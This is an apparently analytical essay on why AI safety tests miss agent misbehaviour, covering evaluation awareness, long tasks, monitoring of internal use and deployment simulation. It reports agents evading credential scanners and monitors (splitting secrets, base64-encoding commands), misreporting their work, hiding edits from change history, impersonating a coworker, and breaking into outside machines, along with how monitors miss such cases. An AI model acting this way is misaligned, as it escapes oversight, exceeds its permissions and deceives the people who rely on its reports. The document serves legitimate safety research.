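A model's surroundings change during a long task, as colleagues edit files and passwords expire, but they stay mostly fixed during a ten-minute test. In one of the milder cases OpenAI described, a model noticed that a previously live resource was missing and started searching other machines. Models can also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested, which can add to the differences between tests and internal use.

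A model can also change after testing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) considers systems that keep learning from their users. Its example is a coding assistant that refuses some security-related requests. Users often object that they are security professionals, and many of them are. If the assistant learns from what satisfies users, it will gradually refuse less, although nobody has attacked it or decided to change its policy. The test results then describe an earlier version of the assistant. Repeating the tests continuously may not solve this, because the assistant could also learn from the tests and get better at passing them.

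The post adds that continual learning was not yet used at scale in the most advanced models. An assistant that remembers a user's name or looks up a document does not count, because its weights stay fixed. Continual learning therefore does not explain the failures of 2026, but once models had it, any test result would eventually go out of date.

### Permitted steps and a forbidden outcome

Tests and safeguards that judge each action separately can also miss a failure even when they check every action involved. For example, an office agent might be allowed to buy supplies on its own but need a manager's approval for any purchase over $1,000. An employee asks it for six chairs at $200 each, and the agent places three orders of two chairs, at $400 per order. A checker that judges each order separately will pass all three, even though the agent has spent $1,200 without the approval the rule was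 meant to ensure.

A checker that adds up recent orders would catch this. It would also stop an agent that buys two chairs for each of three departments with separate budgets, which may be proper. The checker needs information about what the orders are for to tell the two cases apart. OpenAI's paused model got past the credential scanner much as the chair-buying agent gets past the limit. It split the credential into two disguised fragments and joined them only when the program ran.

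*SafetyDrift* (2026) formally defines the problem as a sequence in which every action is safe in its immediate context but the whole sequence violates a safety rule. For example, reading an internal document and sending an email are each fine, but an agent that reads a document containing passwords and then emails the contents has leaked them. The paper's sequences typically had 2 to 25 steps, so the problem can occur in short tasks, but it is harder to manage in long ones. A task of 50 steps contains 1,225 pairs of steps, and a task of 5,000 contains about 12.5 million. Nearly all of these pairs are harmless, but there are too many to write a rule for each.

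Wang and colleagues describe a stranger case, in which an agent at a simulated software company had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find a repository. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The chat software allowed the renaming, so a check of the agent's access rights would have found nothing wrong, even though the task gave it no reason to touch the user accounts.

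Reading the whole trajectory afterwards would reveal all of these failures, but possibly too late to prevent the harm. *PASTABench* (2026), a collection of 1,139 trajectories for testing monitors, therefore marks the first observable sign of risk in each trajectory and the point at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. In the chair example, the first order looks ordinary, the second hints at the risk, and the third exceeds the limit, so a useful monitor has to act between the second and the third.

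### Whether more and longer tests would be enough

Developers miss common failures largely because they run too few tests and stop them too early. Kaur calculates that 299 tests without a failure are enough to make a failure rate of 1 in 100 implausible. Better tests can also reduce the number needed. Kaur considers an adversarial campaign that would expose 90 percent of unsafe models and wrongly flag 10 percent of acceptable ones. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000, one such campaign provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary test prompts.

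Running more and longer tests would also account for the effects of trial count, task length and persistence, as long as the agent gets as many attempts as in real work and keeps its progress between them. This is hard to do because 30,000 test runs of 5,000 steps each come to 150 million steps for every model and every kind of work. More tests of the same kind would still not include the missing service failure or the second set of instructions. They also wouldn't help with the chairs if each order were still scored separately.

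Williams and colleagues offer a better version of the sceptic's argument. If testers draw their cases at random from records of real use, the cases will have the right mix of tasks and include awkward instructions. Testers then need only sample enough cases and have an auditor, human or automatic, that recognises misbehaviour in them. This removes much of the mismatch, and an auditor that reads whole trajectories can also catch forbidden outcomes that result from a series of permitted steps.

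The remaining gaps are narrower but include some of the worst cases. Williams and colleagues concede that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million; by the formula above, the chance of missing it is about 90 percent. Usage also changes, and old records contain no examples involving a tool or permission that staff have only just received. The records also come from an earlier model. If that model gave up whenever it met an access restriction, they contain no examples of what a more persistent model would do after getting past one.

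## Controlled experiments on test recognition and long tasks

Tests and staff use differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show which difference causes a failure. A controlled experiment changes one condition, keeps the rest fixed and measures how the model's behaviour changes. Researchers have run such experiments on evaluation awareness, the rules an agent receives and the length of a conversation.

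### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

The most direct way to measure test recognition is to show a model a record of an interaction and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues, who introduced the term "evaluation awareness" in 2025, found that frontier models can tell the two apart, according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026). But the question itself suggests a test, and a model that answers correctly might never have considered whether it was being tested during its task.

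Researchers can also read the chain of thought and count how often the model mentions a test unprompted. In an early result from September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 percent in one experimental training run. The figure alone does not show whether the model's behaviour also changed.

Counting how often models mention a possible test and asking them directly whether they are being tested can give opposite results. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes a way to simulate models helping with safety research inside an AI company. In simulations of this kind, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 17.1 percent of cases when it could reason first, compared with 36.3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when testers asked directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better at telling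 tests from ordinary work. A developer that only counted mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

Newer models may also leave more out of their reasoning. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes giving agents a long task and a harmful side task that they had to hide from a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74 percent of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26 percent. This shows that a model can act on something its chain of thought never mentions, but it is not evidence that these models hide their thoughts about tests, because Anthropic had told both to avoid suspicion.

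The remaining method looks inside the model. As a model processes text it produces large sets of numbers called activations, and a probe searches these for a pattern that goes with being tested. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presented it as a real user's request and the other as an evaluation. At each layer of the model they calculated

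v = average of (activations for the real-use prompt − activations for the test prompt)

A new prompt's score measures how far its activations point in the direction of v, and a low score means the model represents the prompt as test-like.

They applied this to six openly available models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. At the best layer of each model, the probe ranked a random real prompt above a random test prompt more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. However, GPT-5.4, acting as judge, found no sign of evaluation awareness in at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to test prompts. The probe's score for how test-like a prompt was correlated only weakly with whether the model mentioned a test. The correlation never reached 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction did at least as well as v.

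The probe is far from perfect, and the real and test prompts also differed in topic, style and length. But v is probably more than a by-product of wording, because when Heidari and colleagues pushed activations in four of the models towards the test-like side, three of those models mentioned being tested more often. Awareness also grew with training. In the larger of two Olmo 3 models, the share of answers with at least a weak sign of it rose from 0.9 percent before any fine-tuning to 6.1 percent in the final reasoning version. These results don't measure misconduct, and the 2026 papers that Heidari and colleagues cite seem to disagree about how much awareness affects it. One title claims a "limited effect on behaviour", and another claims that voiced awareness "inflates measured safety".

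### Suppressing the representation of being tested

Anthropic's experiment on Opus 4.6 measured the model's behaviour. The company derived four activation patterns for test recognition from paired statements, such as one that the assistant is being tested and one that it is simply having a conversation. It then subtracted each pattern from the model's activations while the model worked, at roughly the greatest strength that did not garble the output. As a control, it subtracted irrelevant patterns, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving.

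Anthropic first ran its automated audits, in which another AI model puts the target through many scenarios and scores its behaviour. Suppressing the testing-versus-conversation pattern made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour. The other three patterns and the controls had much smaller effects. With suppression, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than the unmodified Opus 4.5 but less than the unmodified Sonnet 4.5, so its behaviour stayed within the range of models Anthropic had already released.

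Cooperation with users who wanted to do harm and with harmful system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) increased most. Self-preservation, power-seeking and unprompted deception of users rose less. In separate tests that gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, frame someone for a crime or sabotage research, misconduct stayed near zero under every condition. Scores on biology questions did not change, which is some evidence that the model was not deliberately underperforming.

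Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave better when it thinks someone is testing it, in which case it would help with misuse more often in real use than the audits suggest. Alternatively, wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. A request that looks staged often looks suspicious for the same reasons, and the model might have the same doubts about a real user with bad intentions. Suppressing those doubts would then disable a defence that also works in real use.

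The effect was strongest for misuse, which fits the second reading fairly well but does not rule out the first. Real conversations could help to decide between them. If the unmodified model also suspects a test when real people try to misuse it, and then refuses, its suspicion is useful outside the laboratory. If it suspects a test only when it is being tested, and helps real misusers, the audits are too favourable.

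The near-zero results on blackmail and similar tests are weaker evidence than they look, because suppression may not have removed the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic checked the blackmail test using an "activation oracle", a tool that describes activations in words. Suppression almost eliminated spoken mentions of a test, but the measured rate of unspoken awareness remained fairly high. This measure could overstate awareness, because Anthropic sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if the oracle's description of any one of them suggested it. If the oracle made independent mistakes on just 2 percent of tokens, it would wrongly flag about 64 percent of transcripts in which the model was unaware.

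Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* included an experiment of this kind in 2025, and the company has repeated it on later models. Suppression made Claude Mythos Preview behave slightly worse. In Claude Opus 4.7, it increased deception more than in any earlier model. Anthropic called this moderately concerning but still released the model. The second reading explains the increase in deception less easily, because a model can be honest without recognising a malicious user. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than its predecessors and that its internal representations largely separate tests from real use, but that the behavioural effects have been "only modest" so far.

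METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 and warned that evaluation awareness may weaken the company's alignment assessment. METR knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. Apollo Research declined to give a formal verdict on Opus 4.6 because the model so often mentioned being tested. The forum post *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness in that later model too, and that many of the evaluators are models from the same family and may share its blind spots. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

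### Mistaking a real system for a test

Recognising a test does not always improve conduct. In January 2026 an early version of Opus 4.6 attacked a real organisation during a security exercise, a fourth case alongside the three that Anthropic disclosed in July. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* describes how the model accidentally broke its target, which made the task impossible. It tried to leave the exercise eight times, but the environment had no way to exit, so it looked for other ways to finish. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. The model found a third party's machine, mistook it for part of the exercise, and used a password it found there to gain administrator access.

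The possibility that the machine belonged to an unrelated party came up in only 1 percent of the model's reasoning blocks. When Anthropic later questioned the model many times about the incident, 79 percent of its answers described the machine as a target built for the exercise, and the other 21 percent described it as a real machine that was still part of the exercise. Such answers are reconstructions rather than records of what the model computed at the time, but these agree with the reasoning from the run.

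This is a single incident, not a controlled experiment, but it complicates the idea that models behave best in tests. The model correctly recognised that it was in a test but misjudged where the test ended. During internal deployment, an agent that wrongly suspects a test could likewise treat its company's live systems as part of the test. Making a model less likely to suspect a test might therefore make it behave worse towards malicious users but take more care with real machines.

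### Telling the agent the rules

In Siren, a test it published on 24 November 2026, Anthropic gave Claude models routine tasks in 26 simulated sandboxes. It had deliberately weakened the sandboxes and placed something useful for the task just outside. An agent that got out entered a second sandbox with no connection to the real world.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that recent models reached, tried to reach or looked outside the sandbox in 21 to 32 percent of more than 1,700 scenarios, though they rarely misused what they found. When the system prompt described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2 percent or less.

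A few lines of text produced at least a tenfold drop, which suggests that many of these agents did not know, or did not consider, that the boundary applied to them. Developers can easily add such text. But spelling out a sandbox and its rules may also make the scenario look more like a test of obedience, so some of the drop could come from evaluation awareness. Anthropic could test this by combining Siren with its suppression method and checking whether stating the rules still produces a drop.

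In the NanoGPT episode, OpenAI's model left its sandbox despite an instruction to post only to Slack. But that instruction was about where to post and conflicted with the contest's rules, while the rule in Siren described the boundary itself.

ETV Bharat also gives figures by model: 25.8 percent for Claude Mythos 5, 12.7 percent for Mythos 5.1, and 0.6 to 1.6 percent for Mythos 5.2 and Claude 5.5. Anthropic links the improvement to extra training against breaking rules during independent work. That is plausible, but the models also differ in many other ways, so comparing them is less informative than the comparison in which only the prompt changed.

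### Longer conversations

On 13 November 2026 Anthropic published a paper on the limits of single-prompt safety tests. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes its warning that a model which handles the first message well "may respond inappropriately by the fifth". Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes an example from the paper in which a user plans a romance scam but presents it step by step as help for a recently widowed relative who wants a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, and only the whole conversation makes the user's intention clear.

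Anthropic recommends that a second AI model play the user and respond to the tested model, so that each conversation can develop differently. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. Anthropic also distinguishes observational tests, which record how a model behaves, from causal tests, which check whether a particular intervention changed the behaviour.

The grading rule is sensible for safety, but it makes the effect of conversation length hard to study, because a longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail even if its answers never get worse. To see whether they do get worse, a researcher has to compare individual answers from different points in a conversation.

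Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three openly available models on two harmful requests over long conversations. Another model played a persistent attacker, and a classifier labelled every response as safe or unsafe. On the first turn, 85 to 100 percent of responses were safe, depending on the model and the request. The share fell to between 38 and 61 percent by turn 11 and to between 15 and 44 percent by turn 101, so a test of five or ten turns would have missed much of the decline.

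The models got worse, but length may not be the reason. By turn 101 the attacker has applied pressure a hundred times, and the conversation may already contain harmful answers that make further ones more likely. A comparison with equally long conversations that are harmless until a final harmful request would separate the effect of length from that of pressure. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that most of 15 commercial models did worse in longer attacks but that some did better.

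Scoring only the end of a conversation can miss unsafe behaviour earlier on. *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (2026) labelled both the reasoning and the answer at every turn of 15-turn dialogues with three reasoning models, 6,750 turns in all. A model could adopt an unsafe position early and keep defending it, yet refuse on the final turn as often as a well-behaved model. In some turns, the model correctly identified the request as unsafe in its reasoning and concluded that it should refuse, but then supplied the harmful content in its answer. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have passed those turns.

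These results all concern users who want something harmful. An employee who asks an agent to fix a bug applies no such pressure, and the agent's context fills up with files and error messages instead of arguments. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would break a rule on its five-thousandth step, but they make it less safe to assume that good conduct at the start of a long interaction will last.

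OpenAI's explanation for its agents' behaviour is that they remember instructions less well on long runs. An experiment could test this by giving an agent a rule at the start and a temptation to break it after 50, 500 or 5,000 steps. In half the runs, the agent would get a reminder just before the temptation. If violations increased with length only in the runs without a reminder, forgetting would be the likely cause. If they increased equally with and without reminders, the cause would have to be something else, such as growing persistence after many failed attempts.

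### How much each cause explains

None of these experiments varies evaluation awareness and task length independently in the same agents, so they cannot divide the gap between tests and internal use into shares. It may not even have fixed shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent misbehaves in 1 percent of short tasks when it suspects a test and in 2 percent when it does not. In long tasks, the rates are 3 and 10 percent:

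| | Suspects a test | Does not suspect a test |
|---|---|---|
| Short task | 1 | 2 |
| Long task | 3 | 10 |

A developer that tests with short, recognisable tasks measures a rate of 1 percent, and its staff then see 10 percent in long, real tasks. Length alone accounts for 2 of the 9 points of difference, and the model not suspecting a test accounts for 1 on its own. The other 6 appear only when both conditions change, so no calculation can assign them to one cause.

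The measured effects are also hard to rank. Stating the rules made a much larger difference in Siren than suppressing awareness did in Opus 4.6, but the models and kinds of misconduct differed. Salmani and Lewis found a large decline, but in models much smaller than the ones companies use internally.

Evaluation awareness is a poor explanation for the misconduct in the best-documented cases of 2026. OpenAI's long-running model broke out of its sandbox during an evaluation, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were working on an evaluation. Models that behaved well whenever they recognised a test would not have done either. Persistence and impossible or conflicting instructions are better explanations for these cases.

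But these were tests of ability, which a model may treat as puzzles to solve by any means. The same model could still recognise a test of conduct and behave well because it is being tested. Evaluation awareness might then explain why a developer's conduct tests found no problems, even if it does not explain why the model misbehaved elsewhere. Tests built from records of real use reduce the risk of recognition because they contain fewer cues that they are tests.

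Some recent precautions also make tests less like internal use. Ryan reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped running many evaluations that give models internet access after its own incidents. The pause protects outsiders from agents under test, but staff may still give the finished model internet access, and the company then has less evidence about how the model will use it.

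## What monitoring of everyday internal use has found

Experiments can isolate a cause, but measuring how often agents misbehave in the conditions staff create requires records of real work. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published findings from such records. Both found that misaligned actions were rare, and both had serious incidents within months.

### OpenAI's coding agents up to March 2026

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. After an agent had finished, GPT-5.4 Thinking read everything the agent had seen and done, including its tool calls and chain of thought. This monitoring covered 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups.

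The monitor graded sessions by severity, and people reviewed the more severe cases within 30 minutes. OpenAI reserved the highest level for rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. IT Brief UK reports that the monitor checked tens of millions of trajectories over five months, and no real conversation reached the highest level. About 1,000 conversations reached the moderate level and went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security teams. Many of these were tests by OpenAI staff.

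If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, at most 1 trajectory in 20,000 triggered a moderate alert, and the rate in genuine work was lower. For the highest level, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 6.7 million, but only if the monitor catches every case. If it catches a share s of them, the bound on the true rate after n trajectories becomes

p ≈ 3 / (n · s)

With 20 million trajectories and a monitor that catches 1 percent of cases, the bound is only about 1 in 67,000. The monitor could well catch a low share of scheming cases, because a scheming model would try to avoid detection.

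Most of the misaligned actions were attempts to get around a restriction to finish a task. Agents tried to get commands past monitors by encoding them in base64, a format that turns them into unreadable strings. They also called other versions of themselves to do things they were not allowed to do, and tried to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI found that this happened especially when the user's request inadvertently encouraged it. The company had seen no real cases of sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance.

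Some agents also attempted prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text so that a person or model reading it will follow them. In one case, a model was asked "What is the time" hundreds of times and began answering with instructions, including one to delete the folder that holds a user's login keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion. In an online discussion of the study, a reader argued that the model was trying to make the questions stop. One of the OpenAI researchers replied that deleting the keys would not have stopped them, and that the text looked more like a leftover from training against prompt injection. But he mentioned another case in which an agent seemed to inject instructions into itself and might plausibly have ended its loop that way. The monitor's record shows what agents did far more clearly than why they did it, so OpenAI's finding that its agents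 had no motives beyond the task is less certain than its counts of what they did.

Another reader asked whether a scheming model would report on a copy of itself. The researcher agreed that this was a concern. He said that several monitors, including older models, check every trajectory. He added that using the strongest models made sense for now because the main problem was "an obsession with 'completing the task'" or with seeming to complete it.

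An agent focused only on its current task has little reason to protect another agent, which is a reasonable defence against collusion. But a monitor also has a task to complete, and it might do it poorly, for example by skimming a long record to appear finished.

### The comparison with employee reports

According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others. This is good evidence that the monitor catches more than employees happen to notice, but it does not measure what both missed.

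There is a standard way to estimate the total number of incidents from two detectors. If the monitor flags M incidents, employees report E, and B incidents appear in both groups, the estimated total is

M · E / B

Every reported incident here was also flagged, so B equals E and the estimate is M, which would mean the monitor missed nothing. But the formula assumes that the monitor is no more likely to catch incidents that employees notice than those they don't, and in practice conspicuous incidents are easier for both the monitor and employees to spot.

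Suppose there are 100 obvious incidents and 100 subtle ones. The monitor catches all the obvious incidents and 20 of the subtle ones, while employees report 10 incidents, all of them obvious. The monitor has flagged everything employees reported and 110 others, but it has missed 80 of the 200.

The number of reports also matters. If employees reported only 10 incidents, a monitor that catches three quarters of such incidents would still have about a 6 percent chance of catching all 10.

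A participant in the online discussion raised much the same objection and asked how OpenAI tests the monitor against evasion. The researcher answered that a model would first have to think of evading the monitor, and that its chain of thought would currently reveal this. He added that it was now a high priority to train models to obscure their reasoning and test the monitor against them. OpenAI's confidence in March therefore depended heavily on its models continuing to write their plans in their chain of thought.

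### Incidents with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic published a more detailed account in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company had seen a few dozen significant incidents in internal deployment, nearly all of them with earlier versions of the model.

In one incident, a researcher asked the model to end one evaluation, and it shut down everyone's similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. In another, it posted a user's internal code publicly on GitHub. Several times it searched the memory of running programs and obtained credentials that Anthropic had chosen not to give it. Once it found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, and then made sure the edits would not appear in the change history.

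Anthropic's automated monitoring also gives rates, mostly for the earlier versions. The unit is the completion, a single response from the model:

| Behaviour | Share of completions |
|---|---|
| Attempts to get around restrictions | under 0.01% |
| Starting other agents with looser permissions than the user likely intended | under 0.01% |
| Clearly dishonest behaviour | under 0.0002% |
| Unauthorised data transfer | under 0.0002% |

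These rates are per completion, so they are not comparable with OpenAI's, which are per trajectory. An agent may produce hundreds of completions in one session. If sessions averaged 200 completions and each attempt to get around a restriction fell in a different session, a rate of 0.01 percent of completions would mean an attempt in 2 percent of sessions. Anthropic's figure is an upper limit, so the true share may be much lower, but an employee who runs many sessions might see attempts more often than "under 0.01 percent" suggests.

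The attempts were most common when the model lacked access it needed or when an outage or bug blocked its work. When it had no login for Slack or GitHub, it sometimes searched for one. When a bug stopped most commands from running, it sometimes used a permitted command to run arbitrary code. This supports the idea that tests without such obstacles will understate how often agents misbehave.

The dishonest cases were rarer. When staff asked earlier versions of the model to find security flaws in a program, the model occasionally inserted flaws and presented them as existing ones, though only inside a sandbox. One version with read-only permission wrote a command that would have posted a comment on GitHub, but labelled the command a dry run. When the system blocked the command, the model claimed it had been an accident.

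### Whether testing had predicted them

Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these early versions were when it first gave them to staff. In its behavioural tests, every version scored as less risky than Opus 4.6, which may have been correct for the model's average behaviour. Anthropic nevertheless believes that Mythos Preview probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released by then. Staff gave it harder work and wider access and checked on it less often, and its skill meant its mistakes could do more damage.

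Expected harm is the number of tasks times the failure rate times the average damage per failure, and a test of a model's conduct measures only the failure rate. If a new model fails half as often, but staff use it twice as much and each failure does three times the damage, expected harm triples.

Anthropic had some warning from training. The model tried to get around network restrictions in about 0.05 percent of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01 percent. It escalated its own access in about 0.2 percent. Anthropic was concerned but could not tell how this behaviour would carry over to real use.

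Anthropic's February report on the previous model, Opus 4.6, also mentioned "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens in internal pilot usage", as quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. Anthropic could therefore have expected Mythos Preview to look for credentials, though perhaps not to get as far as it did.

Mythos Preview was also the first model that Anthropic tested for 24 hours before staff could use it in agentic tools. A team ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel, found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. The assessments revealed some of the milder problems, such as the model's tendency to claim it had completed steps that it had not, but missed the most concerning behaviours, which were discovered only in monitored internal use.

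Anthropic's explanation closely matches the theoretical reasons why tests miss failures. Its automated tester had trouble simulating very long sessions, and the worst behaviours were too rare to appear in the transcripts it produced. A small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of work across the company, and the one-day limit encouraged them to focus on blatant failures. A longer test would have solved some of these problems, but limiting access would still have reduced the variety of settings tested.

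### How much Anthropic's monitors miss

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes monitors based on Opus 4.6 that read internal sessions after the fact and flag about 1 percent of the traffic they cover. A filter discards 95 percent of one monitor's flags, and researchers read around 50 trajectories a week. Anthropic tested its monitors on known misconduct, which is more informative than comparing them with employee reports.

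That monitor caught all of the artificial transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour, but only five of seven real internal transcripts that staff had selected for recklessness or security risk. Seven cases are too few to give a precise rate, but the result suggests that artificial examples of misconduct can be easier to catch than real ones.

The monitor also did worse on long records. It caught 87 percent of a set of difficult cases, 63 percent when Anthropic put 200,000 tokens of harmless material before each case, and 32 percent when another 200,000 tokens were added after it. Anthropic notes that the last arrangement is less like its real set-up, where the monitor runs many times during a session. Still, long tasks probably give agents more chances to misbehave, and if monitors also miss a larger share of the misbehaviour in those tasks, alerts will understate how much it increases.

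A METR staff member spent three weeks trying to evade the monitors and found a strategy they almost never detected. Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to exploit the known weaknesses without being told about them. That judgement may be right, but the monitors exist partly because such judgements can be wrong.

The filter also loses some cases. Anthropic planted five transcripts of misconduct in a day's traffic, and four made it through the filtering. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the filter did not pass them on, probably because it focuses on behaviour that could lead to much more serious harm. The system did find several cases of dishonesty that nobody had noticed. Any count of incidents from such a system depends on what its designers set it to look for as well as on what the agents did.

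### Later Claude models

In April this monitoring covered only a minority of the work agents did in sandboxes, and it left out reinforcement learning and most evaluations. The break-ins at real organisations that Anthropic disclosed in July happened during evaluations. A letter from Rep. Casar's office points out that the earliest case then known, from April, went unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

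The delay was in fact longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed the January attack by an early version of Opus 4.6. The company found that attack only in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, many evaluations and the logs of subagents (agents that another agent starts). An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This is fairly strong evidence against a large hidden group of similar break-ins, but the search was not designed to count ordinary misconduct by models doing work for staff.

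Tests had given little warning of these incidents either. In June, Anthropic rated the level of misaligned behaviour in Claude Mythos 5 as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. At least two of the incidents, those of January and April, had happened by then, but no one had read their transcripts in the company's records.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that by August Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also had an internal model, Model 2, that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release. Such a model has no outside customers who could notice problems, so the company depends even more on monitoring its own staff's use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, says the company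 has extended its monitoring to most other internal work by agents based on its frontier models.

In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of one underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test similar to Siren, in which Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1.

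However, the 5.2 models were also more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested, and Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the improvement may therefore appear only in tests. Anthropic reviews internal transcripts. If it published rates for 5.2 like those for Mythos Preview, broken down by kind of work, they could help settle whether the improvement extends to real use.

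The risk rating stayed at "low". The blogger thezvi tentatively agrees with this rating in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but notes that Anthropic found the model better at acting covertly than its predecessors. This makes it more likely that monitoring would miss misbehaviour, so finding few problems is weaker evidence that few occurred.

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published comparable findings from its staff's use of its models, so outsiders have no basis for judging whether its agents behave better or worse than those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

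### Why OpenAI's March figures did not predict the later failures

OpenAI paused its long-running model within a few months of its reassuring report, and by July the company's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The March figures may still have been accurate for the work they covered.

The March study covered staff's everyday coding. The attack began in a separate cybersecurity evaluation, where no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning, so even perfect monitoring of the coding would not have revealed what the agents were doing there.

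The long-running model is a closer comparison. Like the agents OpenAI observed in March, which disguised commands to get past monitors, the new model disguised a credential to get past a scanner. But OpenAI had trained the new model to keep working for far longer, and it was better at getting around restrictions. Wider permissions cannot fully explain this, because in the NanoGPT episode the model had no access to outside sites until it broke out. It is not known how its permissions in ordinary staff work compared with those of the agents in the March study.

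The severity scale may also have been falsely reassuring. OpenAI's example of the highest level is coherent scheming, and the long-running model was not scheming when it got past the scanner. If OpenAI had graded such episodes mainly by motive, it might have rated them moderate. "None at the highest severity" could then have remained true even while an agent was publishing the company's unreleased work. Grading motive and damage separately would avoid this.

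An average over tens of millions of sessions can also hide the behaviour of a new model that few people use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that older models cause 500 moderate incidents in 20 million sessions, or 1 in 40,000. A new model then causes 10 in its first 5,000 sessions, or 1 in 500. The new model's rate is 80 times as high, but the combined rate only rises to about 1 in 39,000. To notice the change, a company has to calculate the rate for each model separately, and preferably for long and short tasks as well.

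The March monitor might well have detected both of the long-running model's known failures, because it reviewed whole sessions and the agent's reasoning. But it reviewed them only after the agent had finished, when the pull request would already have been public. SecurityBrief New Zealand notes that faster review could eventually allow checks before an agent acts, and OpenAI later built monitors that can interrupt an agent while it works.

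## Replaying real work to predict behaviour before deployment

Monitoring reveals misconduct only after people have started using a model. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (16 June 2026) describes a way to get similar evidence earlier. In this method, which OpenAI calls Deployment Simulation, an unreleased model responds to conversations that people have already had with its predecessor. Williams and colleagues give the full method and results.

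### How a simulation works

Suppose people are still using GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT, and OpenAI wants to forecast how GPT-5.4 will behave there. It draws recent conversations at random and removes account identifiers and personal details. In each conversation, it picks one user message and deletes everything after it, including GPT-5.2's answer. GPT-5.4 then answers the same message.

An automated auditor searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. The team adds any important ones to its list, writes grading instructions for each kind and then leaves those instructions unchanged. GPT-5 Thinking, an older model, uses them to grade every new answer. If it labels 40 answers in 100,000 as harassment, the team forecasts that rate for GPT-5.4. Once GPT-5.4 is public, the team applies the same instructions to real conversations and compares the resulting rate with the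 forecast.

Few safety tests make predictions that can be checked against a model's behaviour after deployment. A score of 94 percent on a set of difficult prompts, for example, gives no definite estimate of how often the model will misbehave with ordinary users.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour, of which eleven concern disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing tool results or falsely claiming to have finished work. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, OpenAI's own staff, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. The main results therefore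 concern public chat, and the evidence about agents inside the company comes from a separate experiment.

### How close the forecasts came

The main measure of error is a ratio:

error = the larger of (forecast ÷ actual rate) and (actual rate ÷ forecast)

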